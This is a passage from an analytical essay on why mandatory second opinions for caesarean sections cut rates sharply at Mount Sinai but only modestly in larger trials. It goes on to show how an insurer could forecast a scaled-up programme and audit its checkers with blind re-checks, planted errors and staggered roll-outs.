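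Participation was voluntary and doctors faced no sanction for declining, although the hospital's staff and the private doctors who used it had accepted the rules after intense negotiation. A doctor could presumably operate despite an objection, but colleagues would read about it afterwards.

The caesarean rate fell from 17.5 percent of 1,697 deliveries in 1985 to 11.5 percent of 2,301 in 1987, a relative fall of 34 percent. Most of the change was in first caesareans, which fell from 12 to 6.8 percent of deliveries, while repeat caesareans fell by less than a percentage point. Forceps and similar deliveries also fell, from 10.4 to 4.3 percent, so doctors were not simply using them in place of caesareans.

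The share of babies with an Apgar score below 7 five minutes after birth rose from 3 to 4.9 percent. The score rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, with higher scores being better. About 44 more babies had low scores in 1987 than would have at the earlier rate, in a year when about 138 women avoided a caesarean. Gleicher told the Los Angeles Times that small changes in how staff scored the babies might explain the difference. Death rates among babies did not change significantly, but with only about 50 deaths in 1987, a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed. Myers and Gleicher concluded more firmly than these numbers justify that the programme had no adverse effects.

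The fall in the hospital's caesarean rate lasted. Myers and Gleicher (1993) reported in *The Mount Sinai cesarean section reduction program* that after six years the hospital could consistently keep the rate between 10 and 12 percent.

When the first results came out in 1988, Gleicher said that any hospital could do the same with a bit of organisation. The two doctors estimated that their rules could prevent up to 450,000 of the 906,000 caesareans that American surgeons performed in 1986. A cut that size would have brought the national rate down to roughly Mount Sinai's. But Mount Sinai had started well below the national average. If every hospital had matched its relative fall of 34 percent, the cut would have been about 310,000.

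### The Latin American trial

Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004), in *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, tested such a policy at hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico. They matched the hospitals in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to the policy. Thirty-four of the 36 hospitals completed the trial, with a total of 149,276 deliveries. The researchers hypothesised that the policy would cut the caesarean rate by 25 percent.

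London reports in *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* that the procedure was simpler than Chicago's. A doctor who decided on a non-emergency caesarean had to consult another doctor of equal or higher clinical status. The second doctor applied evidence-based guidelines and discussed the case with the first, who made the final decision.

*Implementation and evaluation of nonclinical interventions for appropriate use of cesarean section*, the 2020 protocol for a later trial, reports that the caesarean rate fell from 26.3 to 24.7 percent at hospitals with the policy and rose from 24.6 to 24.9 percent at comparison hospitals. The difference between these changes, 1.9 percentage points, is a relative fall of 7.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 14.5, far below the hoped-for 25 percent.

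Caesareans during labour fell by 12.6 percent (range 0.6 to 24.7), while planned ones rose by 2 percent relative to the comparison hospitals. The researchers found no difference in deaths or intensive care admissions among mothers or babies.

The figure for the fall in caesareans during labour may be somewhat too high. Before the trial, hospitals assigned to the policy had a higher rate of these caesareans than the comparison hospitals (17 against 15 percent), so some of the later fall could be regression to the mean. The hospitals assigned to the policy also had a higher proportion of women giving birth for the first time (38 against 34 percent).

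Althabe's group calculated that the policy could prevent 22 caesareans during labour for every 1,000 deliveries. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Second opinions reduce CS rate slightly* reports that some experts doubted whether this was enough to make second opinions compulsory, while others welcomed any reduction. The journal that published the trial printed a commentary alongside it, Porter and Bhattacharya's *Preventing unnecessary caesarean sections* (2004), with a subtitle describing the benefit as marginal.

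### How much the second opinions changed directly

Doctors obtained a second opinion for 88 percent of non-emergency caesareans. The second doctor agreed with the first in 96 percent of cases, and the first doctor changed the decision in 2 percent. These figures can be used to estimate how much of the fall in the caesarean rate came from overturned decisions.

| Per 1,000 deliveries at hospitals with the policy | Number |
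|---|---|
| Caesareans expected without the policy | 266 |
| Decisions to operate with the policy in force | about 251 |
| Decisions changed after a second opinion | about 4 |
| Caesareans performed | 247 |

The first number is the sum of the 247 caesareans that hospitals performed and the measured effect of 19 per 1,000. The third is 2 percent of the decisions that reached a second doctor, but it is 5 if the 2 percent refers to all decisions. Overturned decisions therefore explain at most about a quarter of the fall. The real share is probably lower, because the calculation treats every caesarean as a non-emergency and assumes that no woman whose doctor changed the decision had the operation later.

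Chance could account for some of the other 15. The trial's margin of error runs from 1 to 38 fewer caesareans per 1,000 deliveries, so the true effect may have been no larger than the 4 or 5 overturned decisions. But if it was that small, a trial of this size had only about a 7 percent chance of measuring a fall of 19 or more. More likely, the policy also made doctors propose fewer caesareans.

They might have done so because they expected a review (the deterrence effect) or because the guidelines persuaded them. The trial introduced both together, so it can't separate their effects. But the fall was concentrated in caesareans during labour, which suggests that deterrence wasn't the whole explanation, because the policy covered planned caesareans too. Relative to the comparison hospitals, caesareans for fetal distress fell by 22 percent and those for slow labour by 20 percent. In both situations,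 guidelines can give a doctor something else to try before operating.

But guidelines rarely achieve much by themselves. *To C or not to C* cites a 1999 analysis by the physician Elliot Main, who found that centrally issued guidelines had "limited if any effect" on caesarean rates. A plausible explanation for the Latin American result is that the guidelines set out what doctors should try first, and having to discuss the case with a colleague made them try it.

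The policy may also have added less consultation than it seems. Similar proportions of women at both groups of hospitals said they had seen or heard of their doctor consulting a colleague about their caesarean. Patients can't observe every conversation, but their answers suggest that doctors at the comparison hospitals often asked for a second opinion without being required to. If so, the trial measured the benefit of making consultation compulsory and tying it to guidelines, which is smaller than the benefit of consultation itself.

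Doctors gave at most about 220 second opinions per 1,000 deliveries, or 12 for each caesarean that the policy prevented. A manager who ignored the indirect effect and counted only the decisions that changed would calculate 50 for each one prevented.

### Who has the final say

Second doctors objected in 4 percent of cases, and first doctors accepted about half of those objections. So a was about 0.5, close to the share of objections that Michigan's Medicaid patients followed.

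Second doctors' frequent agreement with the first doctor limited the programme far more than the first doctor's right to make the final decision. Making every objection binding would have directly prevented only another 4 or 5 caesareans per 1,000 deliveries, raising the total reduction from about 7 percent to 9 percent. To cut caesareans by 25 percent through overturned decisions alone, second doctors would have had to object in 57 percent of the cases they saw, or in 28 percent if their objections were binding.

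A binding rule could also change how both the first and second doctors behave, as it may have done in the states where Medicaid refused to pay if the second doctor objected. Obstetricians have a particular reason to hesitate before blocking a colleague's caesarean, because they may share the blame if the baby comes to harm, while agreeing to an unnecessary one carries much less risk for them. The Los Angeles Times noted that many caesareans are done partly to protect against lawsuits.

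Consultation can also have the opposite effect and support a first doctor who would prefer to wait. Zahroh, Bohren and Betrán (2025), in *Responses to increased rates of caesarean births*, suggest that shared decisions and support from colleagues may ease health workers' fear of blame and litigation. This benefit comes from the conversation. It would be recorded as agreement between the two doctors, or not at all if they talked before anyone had formally decided to operate.

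It is uncertain whether doctors would accept a stricter rule. Before they knew the results, 54 percent of doctors at the Latin American hospitals with the policy rated it as effective or very effective. Eighty-seven percent thought it would be feasible in public hospitals, but only 41 percent thought so for private ones, even though the policy left doctors in charge.

### Did the second doctors defer to their colleagues?

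Agreement in 96 percent of cases could mean that nearly all the caesareans were justified, or that second doctors were reluctant to contradict a colleague. The trial's rule on clinical status stopped first doctors from choosing a junior who wouldn't dare to object, but it did nothing about senior doctors who expect to review each other's cases for years. Mount Sinai's ban on practice partners removed a shared financial interest, but the two doctors would still meet again.

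Testing whether the second doctors deferred to their colleagues would require a judgement from outside the ward. In a later study in Burkina Faso, a computer applied fixed criteria to hospital records and classed about 19 percent of caesareans as unnecessary. If the share in the Latin American hospitals was similar, second doctors who objected in 4 percent of cases identified at most about a fifth of the unnecessary ones.

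That comparison is only suggestive, because the countries differ and some of the Burkina Faso criteria concern whether staff took earlier steps, such as giving oxytocin before operating for slow labour. A second doctor who arrives when the woman is exhausted may reasonably agree that it is now time to operate.

Deterrence could also have produced some of the agreement by removing doubtful cases before a second doctor saw them. If the 15 caesareans per 1,000 deliveries that doctors apparently never proposed had gone to a second doctor who objected to them all, the disagreement rate would have been about 9 percent instead of 4. That is still well below the 14 to 18 percent in McCarthy's mandatory surgical programmes, so deterrence may not be the only reason for so much agreement. But surgeons in those programmes were judging different operations, and nobody has shown directly that the Latin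 American doctors deferred to each other. A hospital could test for deference fairly cheaply by having second doctors write down their opinion before hearing the first doctor's, and comparing the disagreement rate with that of ordinary consultations.

### Why Chicago's fall was larger

| | Mount Sinai | Latin American trial |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with the programme | 1 | 17 |
| Starting caesarean rate | 17.5 percent | 26.3 percent |
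| Fall in the rate | 6.0 points | 1.9 points, against comparison hospitals |
| Relative fall | 34 percent | 7.3 percent |
| Who could give the second opinion | A doctor from outside the first doctor's practice | A doctor of equal or higher status |
| Department reviewed each doctor's rate | Yes | Not part of the policy |
| Time between start and result | Two years | About six months |

The gap may exist because the Mount Sinai study had a weaker design, with no comparison hospital. But chance and the usual biases do not easily explain a fall of six points. Allowing for chance alone, the 95 percent range for the fall is about 4 to 8 points. Regression to the mean is unlikely to have contributed, because the hospital's rate was already well below the national average. The national trend can't explain the fall, because caesareans were becoming more common.

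A bigger worry is that the hospital handled 604 more deliveries in 1987 than in 1985, a rise of 36 percent, and the additional women may have been at lower risk. If 10 percent of them would have had a caesarean under the old rules, the programme itself lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points. If none would have, it lowered the rate by 1.4 points, slightly less than the Latin American policy did. That extreme case is far-fetched, so the programme probably did reduce caesareans by more than the Latin American policy, though perhaps by less than the published 6 points.

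Differences between hospitals explain part of the gap, but starting rates do not, because the Latin American hospitals began with more caesareans and so should have had more room to cut. Leadership seems more important. Gleicher had campaigned for fewer caesareans for years, and his colleagues had negotiated the rules before they took effect. Zahroh and colleagues compared past programmes and found that health workers' willingness to change was the critical factor. Programmes that lacked another component, such as training or clinical protocols, generally needed willing staff to succeed. This pattern comes from programmes whose results were already known, so it still needs testing on new ones, but it fits Chicago well. A trial that assigns a policy to hospitals at random will include departments without a leader like Gleicher.

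Chicago's programme also had more components. Its doctors knew that the department would review every caesarean and compare their individual rates. Bruce Flamm, an obstetrician at Kaiser Permanente in California, told the Los Angeles Times that a similar system there made it very hard for a doctor to keep an unusually high rate. In a Quebec trial of review after the event, hospitals randomly assigned to audit and feedback cut their caesarean rate by 1.8 points relative to the others after statistical adjustment, according to the 2020 protocol. That is almost exactly the effect of the Latin American second opinions. Added together, the two effects would come to 3.7 points, about three-fifths of Chicago's fall, but they probably overlap because the Quebec and Latin American programmes taught doctors similar guidelines.

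The one other test of a similar combination, included in the systematic review *Non-clinical interventions for reducing unnecessary caesarean section* (2011), was less encouraging. It combined mandatory second opinions with feedback at department meetings. After four years, repeat caesareans had fallen significantly but the total rate had not, whereas at Mount Sinai first caesareans had fallen most. The same components can evidently have different effects in different departments.

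The length of follow-up may also matter, since the Latin American researchers measured the effect over six months and Myers and Gleicher measured theirs after two years. The trial may have understated the policy's eventual effect if doctors need longer than six months to change their habits, or overstated it if the benefit fades as consultation becomes a formality. No long-term follow-up of the trial hospitals shows which happened.

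A willing department and the extra reviews seem the most important of these explanations. Deference may have reduced the effect in Latin America, but there is no evidence that Chicago's second doctors objected more often.

Chapman, Nagle and colleagues (2019), in *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*, searched for controlled studies published between 1980 and 2017 and found only one eligible study of mandatory second opinions, the Latin American trial. A forecaster relying only on controlled evidence would therefore have one estimate, with a range that almost includes zero.

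### Programmes that did better at many hospitals

Programmes that expand to many hospitals don't always have small effects. Kaboré, Ridde and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *DECIDE*, at 22 hospitals in Burkina Faso. They judged that compulsory second opinions were not feasible where senior doctors were scarce, so they used audits instead. Staff at half the hospitals learned step-by-step rules for the four most common reasons for a caesarean. Each of these hospitals then set up a committee of doctors and midwives to review recent caesareans against the rules and report its findings to colleagues. Staff also received weekly text-message reminders.

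Unnecessary operations fell from 19.0 to 6.6 percent of caesareans at these hospitals and rose from 18.3 to 23.3 percent at the others. The committees met after the operations, so they could not overturn the decisions they reviewed and could only influence later ones. This supports the idea that most of the benefit in Latin America came from doctors changing their own decisions, although training and reminders also contributed in Burkina Faso.

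The Burkina Faso researchers measured the share of caesareans that were unnecessary, so their result cannot be compared directly with the 7.3 percent effect in Latin America. If the number of necessary caesareans stayed the same, then for every 100 caesareans before the programme, the audited hospitals would have performed about 87 afterwards and the comparison hospitals about 107. That is a fall of about 19 percent relative to the comparison hospitals, between two and three times the Latin American effect.

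Even this result may overstate the programme's effect. The computer classified each case from hospital records, and trained staff knew which details made a caesarean count as necessary, so better record-keeping may explain some of the improvement. Staff also had more to learn, because general practitioners and midwives with limited obstetric training made some of the decisions. However, the final measurements covered six months when the researchers no longer supervised staff.

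Kaboré's results on safety were inconclusive. Deaths of babies around the time of birth rose from 4.95 to 6.32 percent of caesareans at the audited hospitals and fell from 5.80 to 4.29 percent at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Avoiding low-risk operations would also raise the rate without any extra deaths, because the remaining caesareans are riskier on average. If none of the deaths had followed an unnecessary caesarean, this effect alone would raise the rate from 4.95 to about 5.7 percent. The rest of the increase is worrying enough that a larger programme should track deaths among all births.

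In the United States, Flamm, Kabcenell and Berwick (1998) reported on 28 health care organisations that worked together for a year to lower their caesarean rates. Participants attended three two-day meetings, held weekly conference calls and drew up their own plans with help from experts. Fifteen percent of the organisations cut their rates by at least 30 percent, and half cut them by 10 to 30 percent.

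If no organisation's rate rose, the average fall was at least 9 percent. That is larger than the fall in the Latin American trial, but these organisations wanted to change, and the figure comes from a before-and-after comparison. Results varied widely. Mount Sinai's 34 percent fall would have ranked in about the top four of the 28, while about ten organisations cut their rates by less than a tenth or not at all. Gleicher's claim that any hospital could do it looks wrong even for hospitals that volunteer.

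More recent American programmes also relied on continuing support for hospitals. Healio's *Cesarean delivery rates decline in California after efforts supporting vaginal birth* (2024) reports that low-risk, first-time caesareans fell between 2015 and 2019 at hospitals that had joined collaboratives offering such support, and that the falls were not associated with particular kinds of patient or hospital. In *Cesarean Rate Reduction at Scale Is Possible* (2026), a Michigan study, Moniz, Bourdeau and colleagues acknowledge that large American efforts have had mixed success, but argue that intensive support for each hospital can work. Their study had no randomised comparison, and the 20 hospitals that received the standard level of support had all started with rates above 30 percent, so regression to the mean could have contributed to the reduction.

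Audit and feedback can fail too. An older trial listed in the 2020 protocol compared hospitals where a respected local colleague taught doctors guidelines, hospitals where doctors had their caesareans audited, and hospitals with neither. Among women who had already had a caesarean, 53.7 percent had a planned repeat operation where a colleague taught the guidelines, compared with 69.7 percent under audit and 66.8 percent with neither. The 2011 review found errors in the trial's calculations of statistical significance, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, audit showed no sign of helping, and a trusted colleague may persuade doctors who are not swayed by audit figures.

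Single hospitals still report large falls in their caesarean rates. *How structured cultural changes can reduce cesarean section rate* describes a Danish hospital that cut its rate by 43 percent over nine years. The paper also expresses hope that other hospitals can copy the programme, but in conditional terms, whereas Gleicher was certain.

### Newer tests

*Mandatory second opinion to reduce caesarean section rate among low-risk pregnant women* (Ntiyakunze, Amri Kyaruzi and colleagues, 2025) examines a policy at a private hospital in East Africa linked to Aga Khan University. Much like the Latin American policy, it required doctors to get a second opinion before a caesarean in two low-risk groups. The caesarean rate in these groups was 45.5 percent between May and December 2022 and 41.3 percent in the same months of 2023, after the policy began.

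The researchers reported a relative risk of 0.921, a fall of about 8 percent, with a 95 percent range from a 25 percent fall to an 11 percent rise. They correctly concluded that a second opinion alone did not significantly reduce caesareans, but the study was too small to show that the policy failed. It would have needed about 2,200 low-risk women in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 45.5 to 41.3 percent. The hospital had only 941 deliveries of all kinds in the first period and 1,107 in the second.

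The study had no comparison hospital, so it adds little to the evidence, though its estimate is very close to the 7.3 percent found in Latin America. Chicago's 34 percent fall is outside the study's range, which is evidence against expecting a fall that large. The hospital is private, and most of the Latin American doctors had doubted that the policy was feasible in private hospitals.

A larger trial, QUALI-DEC, could provide more evidence on audits. Its protocol appeared in 2020, and it involved 32 hospitals in Argentina, Burkina Faso, Thailand and Vietnam. The programme combined respected local doctors who promoted guidelines, audits with feedback, a booklet to help women choose how to give birth, and companions during labour, but it did not require a second opinion before a caesarean. In *Reporting the QUALI-DEC intervention to optimize cesarean section use*, Dumont, Gialdini and colleagues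 (2026) describe how hospitals carried out the programme between July 2022 and April 2024. They judge it feasible in all four countries but do not report its effect on caesarean rates.

The trial's registry entry at ISRCTN (2020), last edited in January 2026, lists no article that reports that effect either. The European Union's research database lists a project report on it (CORDIS's *Resultados de proyectos*), but the project's last periodic summary there describes only the benefits the researchers expected.

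At least one component reached few of the women it was meant for. Nguyen, Betran and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of a decision aid to promote shared decision-making*, surveyed 2,368 eligible women who had given birth at the participating hospitals. Eighty percent had never heard of the decision-aid booklet or its phone app, and 11 percent had used either one outside their antenatal visits (about 1 percent in Burkina Faso). Late in pregnancy, users were less likely to prefer a caesarean, but women who choose to read such a booklet may differ from those who don't. With coverage this low, the booklet can have had little effect on the hospitals' overall caesarean rates.

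The QUALI-DEC results have not yet appeared. The organisers deliberately chose hospitals with high caesarean rates and did not assign them at random, and the main analysis has only six months of data from before the programme. Any early fall in caesarean rates could therefore be partly regression to the mean. The planned 48 months of later data should at least show whether a fall lasts, which the Latin American trial could not.

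## Turning the factors into a forecast for the wider programme

An insurer with a successful pilot usually has to decide about expansion before anyone can run a large trial. It can still make a usable forecast, in five steps:

1. Find a reference class of similar programmes and see how their results changed as they grew.
2. Remove any known bias from the pilot's estimate, then shrink it towards the average for similar pilots.
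3. Re-estimate the four terms of the accounting rule (c, e, d and a) for the new sites.
4. Forecast the deterrence effect separately, because checkers' records don't show it.
5. Combine the results into a range. An 80 percent range should contain the true result about eight times in ten.

A forecaster who shrinks the pilot's estimate to allow for luck, lowers the four terms to allow for real losses, and then multiplies by a typical scale-up ratio has deducted both twice, because the ratio already includes them. Scale-up ratios are better used to check the final forecast.

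### Scale-up ratios

A scale-up ratio is the later effect divided by the earlier one. The best-known second-check programmes give these:

| Programme and measure | Early result | Later result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean second opinions, relative fall in the rate | 34 percent | 7.3 percent | 0.21 |
| Surgical second opinions, disagreement rate | 24 percent | 4.9 percent | 0.20 |
| Surgical checklist, relative fall in deaths | 46.7 percent | 8.5 percent | 0.18 |
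| Surgical checklist, relative fall in complications | 36.4 percent | 1.0 percent | 0.03 |

It is mostly coincidence that three of the four ratios are close to 0.2. The margin of error in the Latin American trial alone allows a caesarean ratio anywhere from 0.01 to 0.43. The surgical ratio compares disagreement rates, not effects on patients, and it rises to 0.31 if the starting point is the 16 percent typical of McCarthy's mandatory programmes. The checklist's ratio for deaths drops to 0.09 if one compares percentage-point falls instead of relative falls. The Latin American policy also differed from Chicago's programme in more than size.

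These cases are also well known partly because they disappointed. The checklist did much better in a Norwegian trial at two hospitals, where complications fell from 19.9 to 12.4 percent of operations, according to *Impact of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist on Patient Safety*. This relative fall of 38 percent was slightly larger than the original study's, giving a ratio of 1.04. The trial was small and closely managed, so it doesn't belong in a table of scale-ups, but it shows how much the choice of cases matters. A programme with a low ratio can also still be worthwhile. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, counts guidelines combined with mandatory second opinions among the few measures that high-quality evidence shows can safely reduce caesareans.

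Reviews of other health programmes chose their cases more systematically and found higher ratios. *How effective are physical activity interventions when they are scaled-up* (Lane, McCrabb and colleagues, 2021) found ten exercise programmes that had expanded after a successful randomised trial. Six had comparable measures before and after expansion, and their ratios ranged from 0.25 to 1.32, with a median of 0.59. *Scaling-up evidence-based obesity interventions* (McCrabb, Lane and Hall, 2019) found that obesity programmes typically kept three-quarters of their effect or less. Lane and colleagues report that review's median as 0.51, and cite a review of crime-prevention programmes in which the median loss was 55 percent, a ratio of 0.45.

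Lane's review included a programme only if its first trial had found a statistically significant effect. That rule favours trials that overestimated the effect by chance, so some of the drop would have appeared even if the programmes had not changed. But a forecaster usually starts from a pilot noticed for its good result, so ratios with the same bias are the right comparison. Someone who knew only that a second-check pilot had succeeded might reasonably guess a ratio of about a third, which lies between those of the two groups of cases, and allow for anything from zero to 0.8.

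### A worked forecast

Suppose an insurer has required second opinions for back surgery at four hospitals for a year. Judging by comparison hospitals, surgeons would have performed 1,000 operations without the programme. They performed 800, which is 20 percent fewer, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. The programme's records show 880 recommendations for surgery, 80 of which ended without an operation after the second surgeon objected. The other 120 missing operations were never recommended, and the insurer attributes this to deterrence. For simplicity, assume that all 200 avoided operations were unnecessary.

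Suppose also that the true effects of similar pilots average 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The pilot's result then gets a weight of one half, and the shrunken estimate is 15 percent. The 80 overturned decisions were counted directly, so the whole correction applies to the deterrence estimate, which drops from 12 to 7 operations in every 100.

Next come the four terms for the new sites.

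| Term | Pilot | New sites, best guess | 80 percent range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, coverage | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.94 | 1 percent |
| e, share of checked decisions that are wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 68 percent |
| d, chance of spotting an error | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.60 | 23 percent |
| a, chance that an objection changes the decision | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 7 percent |
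| Overturned per 100 recommendations | 9.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 to 4.7 | |

Each guess should have a source. The insurer might estimate coverage from the number of patients who live too far from a second surgeon. For the error share, it could have specialists read old case files from the new hospitals. If they judge 13 recommendations in 100 needless and deterrence removes 3 of those, about 10 of the remaining 97 are needless. The insurer could estimate d by giving ordinary surgeons some of the pilot's cases to review in the time they would really have.

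A survey of staff can help estimate *a*, though only roughly. London reports that in the Latin American caesarean trial, 91 percent of doctors would have recommended the policy for public hospitals but 65 percent for private ones. An insurer that ran its pilot in public hospitals would have reason to lower its estimate of *a* for private ones.

Multiplying the four lowest values together gives 0.5 overturned decisions per 100 recommendations, and multiplying the four highest gives 8.4. That range is too wide, because all four guesses are unlikely to be too high at once. A better method expresses each range as a factor above and below the best guess. Here the factors are 1.1 for coverage, 2 for the error share, 1.5 for d and 1.25 for a. The combined factor F comes from

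ln F = √((ln 1.1)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.25)²) = 0.84

so F is about 2.3. Dividing and multiplying the best guess of 2.0 by 2.3 gives the range in the table. The last column divides each squared logarithm by their sum. The error share accounts for two-thirds of the uncertainty, so the insurer would learn more by reading more old case files than by refining its estimate of coverage.

Deterrence is harder to forecast. The new hospitals have fewer needless operations to deter, and surgeons there are less likely to have an operation stopped by an objection, so 7 per 100 is too high as a best guess. But deterrence doesn't always fall in proportion to objections, as Washington's review of MRI scans showed. The best guess is 3 per 100, with a range from 1 to 9 because so little is known.

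The insurer can then use a spreadsheet to draw thousands of values for overturned decisions and for deterrence, and add them in pairs. The median result is 5.6 needless operations prevented per 100, with an 80 percent range of about 3 to 12. This is 0.28 times the 20 reported by the pilot, near the rough guess of a third, so nothing suggests a gross mistake.

Deterrence contributes more uncertainty than the four terms combined. If the insurer knew that deterrence would be exactly 3, the range would narrow to between 4 and 8. Knowing the exact number of overturned decisions would leave the range at 3 to 11. The calculation treats the guesses as independent, but they are slightly related. Hospitals with few needless operations have fewer to catch and fewer to deter, so the true range is probably a little wider. A full forecast would also subtract operations that second surgeons wrongly prevented.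 People who forecast the spread of tested nudges were too optimistic, and an insurer's own staff may well be too.

### Do the factors predict anything?

Case selection, thoroughness and consultation explain the results of programmes in this field well, but people chose these factors already knowing the results. For the surgical checklist, AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of the World Health Organization checklist on patient outcomes* (2015), a summary of the Norwegian trial, mentions two explanations for disappointing results elsewhere, that care was already good or that hospitals used the checklist badly. Either would explain Ontario's small effect. Differences in the same two factors would also explain Norway's large effect, because complications there began at about five times Ontario's recorded rate and the researchers supervised the checklist's use in person. Since either factor can explain both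 results after the fact, neither would have helped much in predicting them.

Anyone forecasting from starting rates alone would have expected a larger fall in the Latin American caesarean trial than in Chicago, and the trial's researchers were far too optimistic.

In *Early-stage studies to larger-scale trials*, researchers who had expanded childhood obesity programmes gave sensible reasons why pilot effects might be inflated: motivated participants, highly trained staff, missing control groups and closer control by the researchers. But they were interviewed after the event, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have predicted which programmes would disappoint.

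A fair test would have people score each factor before the large programme's results are known. It would cover many programmes, including ones that kept their effect, and compare the forecasts with a simple rule such as "expect half the pilot's effect". No such test of second-check programmes seems to exist, but two studies of health-behaviour programmes come close.

In *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020) listed nine features that can make a pilot misleading and looked for them in 39 pairs of childhood obesity studies. Each pair consisted of a pilot and a larger trial of the same or a similar programme. Effects fell by about a third of a standard deviation more when the pilot had used expert staff and the larger trial hadn't. The extra fall was similar when the larger trial withdrew support for the people delivering the programme,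 changed its length or changed how it measured results. When researchers delivered the programme in both studies, the effect hardly changed.

Staffing and support are the nearest equivalents to thoroughness, so this is mild evidence that thoroughness predicts results at scale. A change in the target audience, the nearest equivalent to case selection, made little difference, but only three pairs had such a change. Nothing on the list resembles consultation.

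After finding these patterns in obesity research, the group applied the same list of features to programmes on smoking, alcohol, violence between people and sexually transmitted infections (von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues, 2024, *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*). This is a better test because the researchers had fixed the definitions before turning to the new fields. In the 47 pairs of pilots and larger trials they could analyse, the effect fell by an average of 0.38 standard deviations where the larger trial dropped one of the features, and by 0.24 where the pilot had none of them.

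The difference is in the predicted direction, though von Klinggraeff and colleagues call it small. The fall of 0.24 is more striking. Pairs with none of the listed features still kept only 33 to 49 percent of the pilot's effect, presumably because of luck, selective publication and features that nobody listed. The features also didn't predict whether the larger trial would find a statistically significant effect. The reviewers scored studies that were already published, so knowing the results could have influenced their scores. On this evidence, a forecaster should rely mainly on the typical drop for the reference class and adjust it moderately for the particular factors.

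Studies that link thoroughness to results within one programme are less useful for forecasting. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) reanalysed 3,702 operations from the Norwegian trial in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*. Once the checklist was in use, teams completed all three parts in 76 percent of operations and none in 11 percent. Surgical infections fell from 7.4 to 3.6 percent overall. Patients received a warming blanket, which helps prevent complications, in 35 percent of operations before the checklist and in 47 percent of those where the team completed every part.

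Where teams skipped the checklist, only 23 percent of patients got the blanket. As at the Dutch hospital, these operations must have differed in other ways, perhaps in urgency or type. They also had somewhat fewer infections than operations before the checklist was introduced, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Some of the improvement may therefore not have come from completing the form.

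### Telling fewer errors from less scrutiny

Once the programme starts to grow, the forecast should use the programme's own data instead of guesses. The disagreement rate is usually available first, and a fall from the pilot's 12 percent to 6 percent could mean either fewer needless recommendations or less careful checking.

A blind re-check can separate the two. The insurer picks cases at random, including ones the checker confirmed, and a panel examines them without knowing what anyone decided. Suppose the panel re-checks 400 cases and the checkers had objected only to wrong decisions.

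| | If surgeons have improved | If checkers have slackened |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the panel judges wrong | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong cases the checkers objected to | 24 | 24 |
| Disagreement rate | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| Error share, e | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Chance of spotting an error, d | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| Wrong cases the checkers let through | 16 | 56 |

The disagreement rate is the same in both cases, but the insurer should welcome the first result and act on the second. The panel must be more reliable than the checkers and must not be prone to the same mistakes, or it will confirm them.

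A re-check that finds 40 wrong cases out of 400 measures e fairly well, with a 95 percent range of 7 to 13 percent. It measures d poorly because that estimate rests on only the 40 errors. If checkers caught 24 of them, d could be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent. At this error rate, finding 100 real errors would take about 1,000 re-checks.

The insurer can measure d more cheaply by planting errors. It slips case files with known faults into the checkers' ordinary work and makes sure no patient's treatment depends on them. If checkers find 60 of 100, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05, and the 95 percent range is roughly 50 to 70 percent. At the same detection rate, the range would be about 40 to 80 percent with 25 planted errors and 55 to 65 percent with 400. Small changes are hard to detect with samples of this size. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall in d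 from 60 to 50 percent, the insurer would need to plant about 385 errors before the change and as many after it.

Using planted errors to measure d introduces its own bias. They may be more obvious than real ones, and checkers who recognise the tests will take more care over them. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which itself makes checkers more alert. This last effect is small if the insurer adds 100 planted cases to 10,000 in which a tenth are already wrong. If only 1 percent are wrong, the same 100 cases double the number of errors, and the measured d will probably be too high.

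In the worked forecast, the best guess for d was 0.40. If checkers then find 60 of 100 planted errors, the test result gets about 94 percent of the weight because it is much more precise than the guess, which raises the estimate to about 0.58. The forecast of overturned decisions rises from 2.0 to 3.0 per 100 recommendations. The range is still wide, from 1.4 to 6.3, because the error share remains a guess. If the insurer also re-checks 400 cases and finds 40 wrong, the range narrows to between 2.2 and 4.1.

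The insurer should write down in advance which results would lead it to retrain checkers, drop a group of hospitals or end the programme. Otherwise it can explain away any result afterwards.

### Staggered, randomised roll-out

Neither method measures deterrence, the largest source of uncertainty in the example. Measuring it requires a comparison with hospitals that don't yet have the programme. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recommend measuring a programme's effect by experiment even after it has expanded, and a staggered roll-out, or *stepped-wedge* trial, is a practical way to do this. Every hospital eventually gets the programme, but a lottery decides the order, so hospitals still waiting serve as the control group.

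Suppose the insurer divides 40 hospitals at random into four groups of ten and starts one group every six months. During the first six months, it can compare ten hospitals that have the programme with 30 that don't. If the number of recommendations falls by 3 percent more in the first ten, that difference is an estimate of deterrence. The insurer can repeat the comparison as each group joins, and the first group's later results show whether the effect fades. Starting with the keenest hospitals would lose most of this information, because those hospitals might have improved anyway.

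The comparison has to be between hospitals with and without the programme in the same months. In a staggered roll-out, data collected with the programme mostly come from later dates than data collected without it, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the programme. In the part of the Norwegian trial that Haugen and colleagues reanalysed, three surgical specialties at one hospital started using a checklist in an order drawn by lot. Orthopaedic procedures made up 52 percent of operations before the checklist and 68 percent after it. The researchers adjusted for this, but randomising the order of only three specialties can't be relied on to balance the differences between them. Scimex's *Trial shows promise in addressing unnecessary caesarean sections* reports encouraging results from a similar design, used to test a WHO guide to care during labour at four Indian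 hospitals, but four is still a small number for measuring an effect precisely.

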